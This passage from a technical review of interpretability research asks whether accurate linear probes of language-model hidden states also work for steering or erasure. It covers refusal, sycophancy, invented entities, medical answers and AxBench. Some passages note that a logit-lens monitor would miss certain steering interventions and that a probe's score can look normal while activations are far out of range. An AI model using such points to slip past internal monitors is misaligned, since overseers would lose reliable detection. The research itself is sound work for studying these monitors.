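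which sets the hidden state's component along v to zero and leaves the rest alone. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words. They then deleted the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. If BERT still predicted missing words as well as before, it had not needed the property in that form. Deleting equally many random directions gave a baseline for the damage that any deletion does. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT needed it.

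Other failures can easily be mistaken for unused information. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half had been edited to make them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from its training data. The model seemed to have computed the answer but not used it.

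But most of the information was still present at the last step. The margin between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. "Yes" always scored higher, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "no". Subtracting a constant from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mainly by shifting the margin in the same way. In models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by only 0.010 and 0.008.

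An engineer who saw only the probe's score of 0.964 might have tried to steer the hidden states, when moving the threshold would have fixed most of the problem. The probe did add a little information beyond the model's answers, giving the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. In the smallest model, some of the probe's accuracy came from a cue in the conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. Where the edit only swapped the roles in a sentence, a probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was doing some checking against the premises.

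A probe can also detect real information that is too general for control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step. They copied hidden states from this reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

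They then computed a direction for each question from the averages of its helpful and unhelpful states, and rotated the last hidden state of the prompt toward it. Accuracy on direct answers rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they used the average direction for the whole task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without intervention. The probe can detect features that helpful states share across questions, but the right answer depends on features specific to each question.

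That comparison put the average direction at a disadvantage, because a full rotation leaves the state pointing the same way for every question in a task, which overwrites much of the state's information about the question. The question-specific directions are not yet a usable control signal, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed to know the right answers to label the states they used to compute those directions.

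### Directions in which hidden states hardly vary

A probe may get most of its accuracy from information the model uses and still point in a direction that has no effect on the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens with probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth.

The simplest such probe chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on its training examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. To see what this does, describe the hidden states by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one with the most variance to the one with the least, and the hidden states' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Subtract the averages from all coordinates and from the target. Let z be the coordinate along one component and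 f the target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best weight w for this component doesn't depend on the others. It minimizes

Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

where the sum runs over the n examples. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σzf / (Σz² + λ). Dividing top and bottom by n, we get

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of z and f, and σ² is the variance of z.

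Without a penalty, λ = 0 and w = cov/σ². As σ shrinks, the covariance shrinks too, but only in proportion to σ. It equals ρσσ_f, where ρ is the correlation between z and f and σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. So

w = ρσ_f / σ

and for any fixed correlation other than zero, the weight grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The correlation need not mean anything. In a sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target typically has a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero as σ does.

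For example, a probe might be fitted to 10,000 examples of a target with a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 10 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.05. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a chance correlation of 0.01, so its weight is 1. The second component typically contributes only 0.01 to the prediction, compared with 0.5 for the first, because its coordinate is so small. But it accounts for 99.75% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector, so a push along that vector goes almost entirely in a direction that correlates with the target only by chance. A penalty with λ/n = 1 cuts the second component's weight to 0.0001 and leaves the first's at 0.0495.

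The Fisher discriminant also divides by variance, so Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors may share this weakness.

Emneby and colleagues tested two models. The first was a four-layer toy transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state. The researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what the network should output if an intervention changes them. The second model was Llama-2-7B, from which they tried to read the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved toward the other person's.

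For comparison, they also trained directions by gradient descent to make such interventions succeed, regardless of how well the directions predicted anything. They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and picked the probe that worked best in interventions. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Model | Direction | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Angle to intervention-trained direction |
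|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the probe without a penalty fitted the target best but barely moved the output. Intervening with it in Llama gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. In the toy transformer, 91.5% of its squared weight lay along a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably little more than rounding error. The ridge probes fitted worse, but their directions were only 26 to 29 degrees from the intervention-trained ones. (For the toy transformer, this is the angle between planes, because the three probabilities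 have two degrees of freedom.) The intervention results determined only the size of the ridge penalty, so this is good evidence that ridge probes can find directions the model uses.

Testing on held-out examples doesn't always expose a bad probe, because a correlation can hold in new data even though the network never uses it. Such a test would have exposed the bad probe in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues split the Llama data 80/20, the error of the probe without a penalty rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The test would not have worked in the toy transformer, where the probe without a penalty had a much lower error than the ridge probe on held-out sequences (0.0004 compared with 0.005) but was still useless for intervention.

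More regularization is not always better. As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the direction of the mean difference. In Llama, as λ increased, the ridge direction moved closer to the intervention-trained direction and then away from it. The best ridge direction also put little weight on the component with the most variance, so ridge does more than favor high-variance components.

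These tests only cover changes of natural size. A swap along a direction in which people's hidden states hardly differ will change the hidden state very little, so we would expect the output to stay the same. A much larger push along the same direction might well have an effect, but Emneby and colleagues avoided such pushes because they can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Their results therefore show that these directions don't carry the model's own information about birth years, but leave open whether a larger push along them could matter. Even the best directions gave only partial control in Llama, roughly halving the error. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, while most probes are classifiers.

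### What steering and erasure can each establish

Pushing a hidden state along a direction may change a behaviour, but that doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of a two-coordinate hidden state, and a probe direction is v = (0.28, 0.96), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. A push of length 10 along v still moves the first coordinate by 2.8, which may be enough to change the behaviour. A strong push can also change the behaviour by producing hidden states that the model never reaches on its own.

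Erasure tests whether the model needs the direction. In the example, erasing v from the hidden state (1, 0) gives (0.92, −0.27). The first coordinate, which the model uses, keeps 92% of its value, so the behaviour would probably continue, showing that the model did not rely on v.

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 blog post, applies both tests to refusal and sycophancy in several open models, with mean-difference directions and with probes trained by logistic regression. Subtracting the direction at increasing strength steadily reduced the behaviour in every case. Erasing it often did not:

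| Model and behaviour | Does erasing the mean difference reduce it? | Does erasing the probe direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | Not at three of four checkpoints |

The post reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout, but its table lists 0.49 for Mistral's mean difference, so that failure may not be an example of an accurate detector failing. The mean difference for Gemma and the probe for Llama's sycophancy are better examples, because both detected and steered the behaviour, yet erasing them did not reduce the behaviour.

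For Gemma, the post's explanation is that the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as formality or length, and these differences end up in the mean difference. Erasing the mean difference then mostly removes these other differences and leaves the part that drives refusal. After the author projected out the main axis of variation within the classes and recomputed the direction, erasing the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. So the mean difference is not always a reliable guide to what a model uses, even though it steered better than the best detector in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

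An erasure that has no effect still doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. The model may hold a copy along another direction or at another token, or later layers may rebuild what is missing. Elazar and colleagues' repeated deletions remove other linear copies in the same hidden state, but not copies elsewhere or information that no linear classifier can read. When an erasure does change the behaviour, it may have removed something else along the same direction, so the comparison with random directions matters. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering (2026)*, a study of medical questions, describes it as still contested whether models causally use decoded information.

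Even if a model needs a signal to produce a correct answer, strengthening that signal may not control the answer. The model may also need many other signals, and strengthening one won't supply the rest.

### Directions that steer but decode poorly

It might also be possible to control a model without accurate detection. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the plural of a word or the capital of a country. A function vector is the mean difference between the model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of the task and its activations on prompts that don't. Nadaf added these vectors to the activations on prompts without examples, for 12 tasks and six models, and measured how often the model then answered correctly.

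Nadaf used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the hidden states of every layer, to check whether the answer was already present without the vector. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and decoding as successful if the right token was among the top ten more than 10% of the time. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where decoding worked and steering failed, but this happened in only three of the 72 combinations of task and model. The reverse happened in ten, both worked in 58, and neither worked in one. With the vector added at layer 4, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

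This result is weaker than it may appear, because the logit lens finds only what the output step can read. Nadaf's neural-network probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the probes had the right answer in their top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control task and 8% for the logit lens. In the other five cases, none of the decoders Nadaf tried found the answer.

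Another problem is that a function vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "give the capital", while the decoders test for the answer itself. When Nadaf put the vectors through the output step, the output was mostly meaningless word fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. At the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's prediction, so a reading of 5.6% there means that the unsteered model was unlikely to name the capital and may never have retrieved it. A probe for the task, rather than the answer, might work well along the same direction.

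The vectors also differed in how much they changed what the logit lens showed. After steering on the first-letter task in base Llama, the right letter still appeared in the lens's top ten at most 3.5% of the time in the intermediate layers. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering on the colour task raised the corresponding figure from 1% to 92%. A monitor that used the logit lens to detect steering would have missed the first intervention and easily caught the second.

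Single neurons can also control a model well without being the best detectors. A neuron in a transformer layer reads the hidden state through one set of weights and, when active, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the passages that activated them and their contribution to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons' activations detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

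But a neuron detects with its input weights and steers with its output vector, so this doesn't show that a single direction can steer well and detect poorly. Gemma's mean difference is closer to such a case. In Sadeghi and Becker's original test, it steered truthfulness well but barely detected it.

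## What happened when accurate probes were used to steer models?

Many researchers have built a probe, pushed a model's hidden states along the probe's direction, and measured how the model's output changed. The results range from complete control to worsening the problem the steering was meant to fix, and both extremes have occurred in the same small model.

### Output format and invented entities

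When Gemma 2-2B writes JSON, its first token is either an opening brace or the three backticks that start a code block. To get their format direction, Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights' vector for the backticks from the one for the brace and scaled the difference to length 1. They added this direction between layers 20 and 25, where the model settles on one of the two tokens.

On 32 requests involving simple sums, every answer kept the code-block markers at steering strengths below 2.5, and none did above 3.5. The steered answers were all valid JSON with the right result. The steering vector was only 0.6% as long as the hidden state. Ten control directions, built in the same way from pairs of unrelated tokens, had no effect. In another test, copying hidden states from a run that produced plain JSON into a run that would have produced the markers removed them in all ten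 trials.

This success is weak evidence about trained probes, because a direction taken straight from the output weights will favour one token over the other when added near the output. A direction computed from hidden states with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked, so the usual method for making a steering vector would not have found it.

Galeone and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect invented entities, using 50 questions about invented entities and 50 matching questions about real ones. The probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. This separation seems to reflect more than odd-looking names, because the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

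Researchers tried several ways to turn a model's internal distinction between real and invented entities into refusals. Steering with the mean difference between the two sets made fabrication worse, probably because it captures differences in how the prompts are built. One feature was active for 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged, and the model lost two correct answers. Switching off the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished the two sets had no effect.

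One detector partly worked for steering. Galeone and colleagues again built it from the output weights, subtracting the average vector for confident opening words such as "The" from the average for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". It detected invented entities almost perfectly, and adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented entities, with no refusals on 50 real ones. Some detectors of invented entities can therefore steer a model, but two with nearly the same accuracy had opposite effects and were almost at right angles (cosine 0.11).

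To get more refusals, Galeone and colleagues rotated this second detector toward a refusal direction, which they built from words such as "No" and "cannot":

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

Here d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detector. At θ = 15°, the mixture is 0.97 of the detector and 0.26 of the refusal part. They tested it on 115 new questions:

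| Type of question | Number | Without steering | With the 15° direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible invented facts | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Easy real facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The model wrongly refused only one of the 55 real questions. Every question received the same push, so the selectivity came from the model. Presumably a push toward caution leads the model to refuse when it has no firm answer, but doesn't stop it from answering questions about well-known facts.

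However, the rotation itself probably did not help. The test compared the rotated direction with no steering, but a comparison with the unrotated detector would have been more informative. In a pilot with 20 invented entities, steering with the unrotated detector produced 85% refusals and steering with the 15° direction produced 90%, a difference of one question. Every angle from 0° to 90° gave between 80% and 90%, compared with 60% without steering. These results fit a simpler explanation, that any push toward cautious or refusing words works reasonably well.

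Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and a control direction does not predict whether steering will work. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine between the two directions built from the output weights was always between 0.12 and 0.20, but the models behaved very differently. Gemma 2-2B fabricated most of the time, Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused 40% of invented entities and Llama 3.2-1B refused all of them. The angle also fails to predict steering for format, which is easy to steer. Its detector and control direction coincide only because Galeone and colleagues used one vector for both. When they built the two independently, the cosine was close to that of random directions.

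A different test may be to check whether the direction that steers the model also works as a detector. The format direction separated the two formats almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This evidence covers only two behaviours, and Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma counts against the test, since it was a good control signal but a poor detector.

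### Correcting wrong medical answers

Getting a model to admit ignorance is easier than getting it to correct its answers, which Ming Liu attempted in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a wrong answer as "overthinking" if the model had answered the same question correctly at least six times out of ten. These errors, 31% of all wrong answers, seem like good targets for steering because the model can evidently find the right answer.

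The probe for overthinking was better than chance, but weak. Using the hidden state at the end of a finished answer, it distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for labeling every error "other". It correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 62.3%, where chance is 50%. With thousands of examples, luck can't explain the result, but the probe fell far short of the perfect detection in Gemma. A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, was more accurate, at 81.5%.

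Liu then tried 29 ways of steering, most of them on all 1,273 questions in the test set. These methods used mean differences, probe weights and combinations of several directions, at various layers and strengths. None reliably improved accuracy. The table gives some of these results, along with results from two other kinds of intervention Liu tried.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
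|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference for the detected type of error, at one layer | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Adding directions computed from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Adding the direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Learned non-linear edit | +2.8 |

The pushes were strong enough to change many answers, but they didn't improve accuracy. At a typical strength they were about 17% as long as the hidden state, and in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. Liu computed the shared direction by averaging the directions from each type of error to correct answers. Adding it moved hidden states toward those of correct answers, yet accuracy fell by 12.1 points.

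A better detector didn't help much. The probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%, but steering based on that contrast raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the noise, and steering more strongly lowered it by 3.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions, targeted steering had no effect, and steering with the shared direction lowered accuracy by 7 points.

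Prompting didn't help either. The best of ten alternative prompts gained 0.6 points, again within the noise, and asking the model to criticize and revise its own answer lowered the score by 5.9 points. So part of the difficulty seems to come from the errors themselves rather than from steering.

When Liu erased the overthinking direction, the model corrected 131 of its answers but got wrong 177 questions it had previously answered correctly. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction to help it answer. Liu suggests that the overthinking signal may share a direction with other computations the task needs, or may itself be part of correct reasoning, but can't determine which.

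Liu measures this overlap with a specificity ratio:

specificity = ‖v − p‖² / ‖v‖²

where v is the direction for one type of error and p is its projection onto the average direction for all three types. The ratio was 0.119, so about 88% of the squared length lay along the shared direction. For a refusal direction, which did steer the model, it was 0.999. Liu suggests checking the ratio before trying to steer, on the grounds that a push along a direction with a low ratio disturbs other computations.

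Liu acknowledges that this comparison has only two points. It is also weak because Liu left refusal out of the average, so the refusal direction had no particular reason to line up with the errors. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would also score above 0.999, and no one would expect it to steer anything. At best, a low ratio could warn of side effects. When Liu included refusal in the average, the ratios moved closer together, to 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal.

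Liu steered refusal mainly to check that the code worked. Of 50 borderline requests, the model refused 4 without steering and at most 9 with it. Its behaviour shifted in the expected direction on seven requests and in the opposite direction on none. The code could therefore change behaviour, but the effect was small and the task was easier.

The only clear improvement came from a small neural network that computed a separate correction for each hidden state:

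h' = h + f(h)

Liu trained a network, f, to move the hidden states of overthinking answers toward the average for correct ones, with a penalty for disturbing states that were already correct. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). The network used the same kind of labelled hidden states as the steering vectors, so those labels contained information that adding a fixed vector could not exploit. But this is a single modest result, and the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

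### Two weaker null results

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more complete failure. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the mean difference between the hidden states that preceded right and wrong answers, then added it to the hidden state just before the model began its answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

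The probes were weak here as well, with best AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the model's confidence in its own tokens was a better detector. The smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably lacked most of the facts it needed, and no steering vector could have supplied them.

Roy and colleagues' result of exactly zero corrections is suspicious. The seven models gave more than 2,400 wrong answers, and almost any change that affects the output should correct a few by luck. Liu's erasure lowered accuracy overall and still corrected 131 answers. Roy and colleagues also report zero corrections when they sampled answers at random, although a model will sometimes get a question right on a second try without any steering. They don't report that the same code changed any behaviour. The steering may therefore have barely affected the output, in which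 case the experiment provides little evidence about the direction.

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Probes on its hidden states could predict to some extent whether an answer would be right. Four of the methods used a probe's weights, a rescaled version of those weights, the gradient of a probe's score, and the mean difference in hidden states between successful and unsuccessful answers. The other three used small trained networks to compute the direction. None of the seven methods consistently raised the success rate.

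Most of these tests covered between 6 and 12 tasks, too few to detect a moderate benefit. The most ambitious method trained a network with reinforcement learning to produce pushes that led to success. On new tasks, the model got 23 of 48 answers right with this method, compared with 22 with pushes of the same size in a random direction and 21 without steering. Some pushes were also tiny. Kirin multiplied directions of length 1 by at most 0.02, while Liu typically used 1.5, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable because hidden states differ in size between models. The rescaled probe direction gave pushes about 50 times larger, but Kirin tested it on only six tasks.

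In a later, somewhat more informative experiment, Kirin trained the model itself to associate a fixed direction with correct answers, so that adding the direction might then raise the success rate. On 90 new questions, adding it raised the rate by 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to +5.0. A large benefit from this brief training is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

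### Hundreds of concepts and dozens of behaviours

AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, tests the same methods more broadly, on 500 concepts. Another model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method scores badly if it fails to introduce the concept or ruins the text. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to test it, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the low scores.

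| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two rows for sparse autoencoders isolate the effect of choosing a direction by how well it detects a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits hidden states into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose description matched the concept, then searched all the features for the one that best detected the concept in labelled examples. The second method detected concepts much better but steered slightly worse.

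ReFT-r1 learns a single vector for each concept, as a probe does, but its training also adds this vector to the model's hidden states and adjusts it to make text about the concept more likely. The learned vectors detect concepts as well as probes do and score over five times as high for steering. So for many of these concepts, the model has a direction that works for both detection and steering. Ordinary probe training doesn't favor such a direction, because its objective doesn't depend on what the model writes.

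Detection on this benchmark is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the probes' 0.940 is weak evidence that they found the model's representation of a concept.

Average scores can hide many cases where steering backfires. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B with mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of questions about its attitudes and behaviour, each with two possible answers. They built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and all seven had a positive effect on average. But steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

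The vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well. The behaviour being steered mattered more. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. It was also more reliable when separation along the steering vector was clear, as in the 2026 study of steering vectors. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent a behaviour as one coherent direction.

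### Choices, facts and long reasoning

The clearest successes change a choice between options already available to the model, such as two output formats, two languages, or answering and refusing. The failures mostly involve finding a missing fact or repairing a long chain of reasoning. This pattern makes sense because a fixed vector is the same for every question. It can make the model more cautious, but it can't supply a different answer to each question, such as Accra for one and 1742 for the next. Mehrafarin and Konstas found the same limit with their average direction for each task.

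Steering probably works less well on long answers. A model often settles whether to refuse in its first few words, whereas a medical answer can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens. Applying the same steering throughout also affects the steps that were going well. In a supplementary test by Liu, steering only the first half of each answer lowered the score by 11 points, while steering only the second half or the whole answer lowered it by 7. This suggests that early disturbances spoil the later reasoning, but the difference is too small to establish that.

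A probe direction can also control answers to reasoning questions in one model but not in a closely related one. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, used questions that tempt people into known errors, such as ignoring base rates. On three types of question, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a probe direction changed the share of answers containing the error steadily, from 31% at one end of the range of strengths to 69% at the other, and the text stayed coherent throughout. In a version of the model trained to reason at length, the same procedure moved the share by at most about 5 points, with no steady trend, even though a probe could still detect the bias.

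Liu and Sreedhar pushed both models at the same nominal strengths, but the models' hidden states may differ in size. The push may therefore have been relatively weaker in the reasoning model, so the results don't establish that long reasoning lets a model recover from it. The success in Llama is also limited because, as Liu and Sreedhar point out, the model can avoid the trap by making a different mistake instead of giving the right answer.

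The type of task can't fully explain these results, because steering also failed on simple tasks. Whether to answer a question about an invented country is a simple choice, yet the mean difference pushed Gemma the wrong way. Braun and colleagues' questions had only two answers, and a third of them moved in the wrong direction. Many of the AxBench concepts are only topics to mention, but probe directions barely worked for them. More plausibly, the kind of behaviour limits what any fixed push can achieve, and the choice of direction determines how much of that the push achieves.

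The evidence for the first part is weaker than the number of null results suggests, because the experiments also differ in other ways. The probes for facts and reasoning were mostly much less accurate than those for format and invented entities, and the format direction came from the output weights instead of labelled hidden states. A fair test would steer both a simple choice and a reasoning task in the same model, using the same method and equally accurate probes. Liu came closest by using the same code for refusal and medical answers, but the refusal effect was small.

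### Would better methods or larger models help?

The failures in these studies could be due to crude interventions and small models. Crude interventions are a plausible explanation for the weaker studies, since Roy and colleagues intervened at one token and some of Kirin's interventions may have been too small to matter. They are a less plausible explanation for Liu's results. Liu varied the layer, strength, number of directions and source of the hidden states, and changed around half of the answers without improving them. Li and colleagues had early success on TruthfulQA by steering only selected attention heads, which suggests that a somewhat less crude method can help.

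Hidden states allow more control than a probe direction delivers. Liu's learned edit improved medical answers a little, and ReFT-r1 steered far better than a probe. But both had extra training to produce useful changes, in the hidden states for Liu's edit and in the text for ReFT-r1. An engineer who wants that control has to train for it, even if the probe is highly accurate at detection.

There is less evidence on how model size affects steering. In AxBench, the average steering score for probes was 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B, while the score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07. Larger models may follow instructions better, which would widen the advantage of prompting. Galeone and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-9B resisted the steering that had worked in the smaller Gemma. In the earlier study of tool use, the probe direction was much weaker than the alternative, even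 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested a wider range of model sizes, including some with more than 70 billion parameters, but used methods that don't rely on probe directions. One of them, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge enters late. It raised the original LLaMA-7B's accuracy on one TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure from 26% to 32%. Across ten models, however, it improved two, left five unchanged and made three worse. It lowered the accuracy of two of the three largest models, which had 70 to 72 billion parameters, in one case from 44% to 39%. Results were similarly uneven for function vectors and a related method across 36 models. This is only indirect evidence about probes, but it gives no reason to expect steering to become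 dependable as models grow.

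## What does an intervention do to the activations that the probe reads?

A probe learns to classify from hidden states that the model produced without intervention, and steering changes those states. After steering, the probe's score may be high only because the intervention raised it, and the hidden state may be unlike anything in the probe's training data.

### Any score is within reach

Suppose a hidden state has the score s = w·h + b and an engineer wants it to have the score t. Adding a vector d changes the score by w·d, so d must satisfy w·d = t − s. Many vectors do. But a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so d must be at least |t − s|/‖w‖ long. A vector along w has exactly this length, so the smallest push is the one that Cheng and Amo Alonso use:

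h' = h + ((t − w·h − b)/‖w‖²)w

Putting h' into the probe gives w·h + b + (t − w·h − b) = t. This holds for any hidden state and any target, even if the probe's weights are random. The calculation doesn't use the text the model goes on to write, so the new score is not evidence about that text.

For example, let w have length 2 and let the state's score be −3. The engineer wants a probability of 0.9999, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 9.21. The score must rise by 12.21, so the push has length 6.1. Suppose that texts with the property produce scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The pushed state lies 4.1 standard deviations above that mean. If the natural scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 50,000 is that high. Aiming for the natural mean instead would give a probability of 95% with a push about half as long.

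However, a probe's score can be ordinary even when the activations are far outside their usual range. The regression probe without a penalty in the earlier example put nearly all its weight on a component with a standard deviation of 0.01. The smallest push that raises its prediction by 0.5 moves the activations by about 0.5 along that component, or 50 standard deviations. The prediction moves by only half a standard deviation of the target, so someone who checked only the prediction would not notice the problem.

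Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer this way in *RAPTOR*. They trained logistic-regression probes at every layer of six models, on six datasets, and tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each probe. At the best layers, the probes averaged 86.6% accuracy. They then computed the steering strength needed at each layer to bring the probe's probability to 0.9999, or to 0.0001 to reduce the concept. They could skip layers with inaccurate probes, and they did not change states that had already reached the target.

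The probes reached their targets in 100% of cases, on all four steering datasets and in both directions. The formula guarantees this, so the figure mostly confirms that the code worked. The median length of a push was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and direction, but the longest was 249.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target doesn't guarantee good text, so they also had a language model rate steered movie reviews. They ran 100 neutral prompts with three random seeds each, and every method compared produced valid output in 160 of the 300 cases. In those 160, the target sentiment scored 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.74 without steering and 2.14 with another kind of probe. Steering therefore raised the probe's probability almost to its maximum, while the text's sentiment rating rose by about an eighth of the scale. The rated texts were of decent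 quality (7.9 out of 10), but the ratings exclude the other 140 cases, where any damage would be most likely to show.

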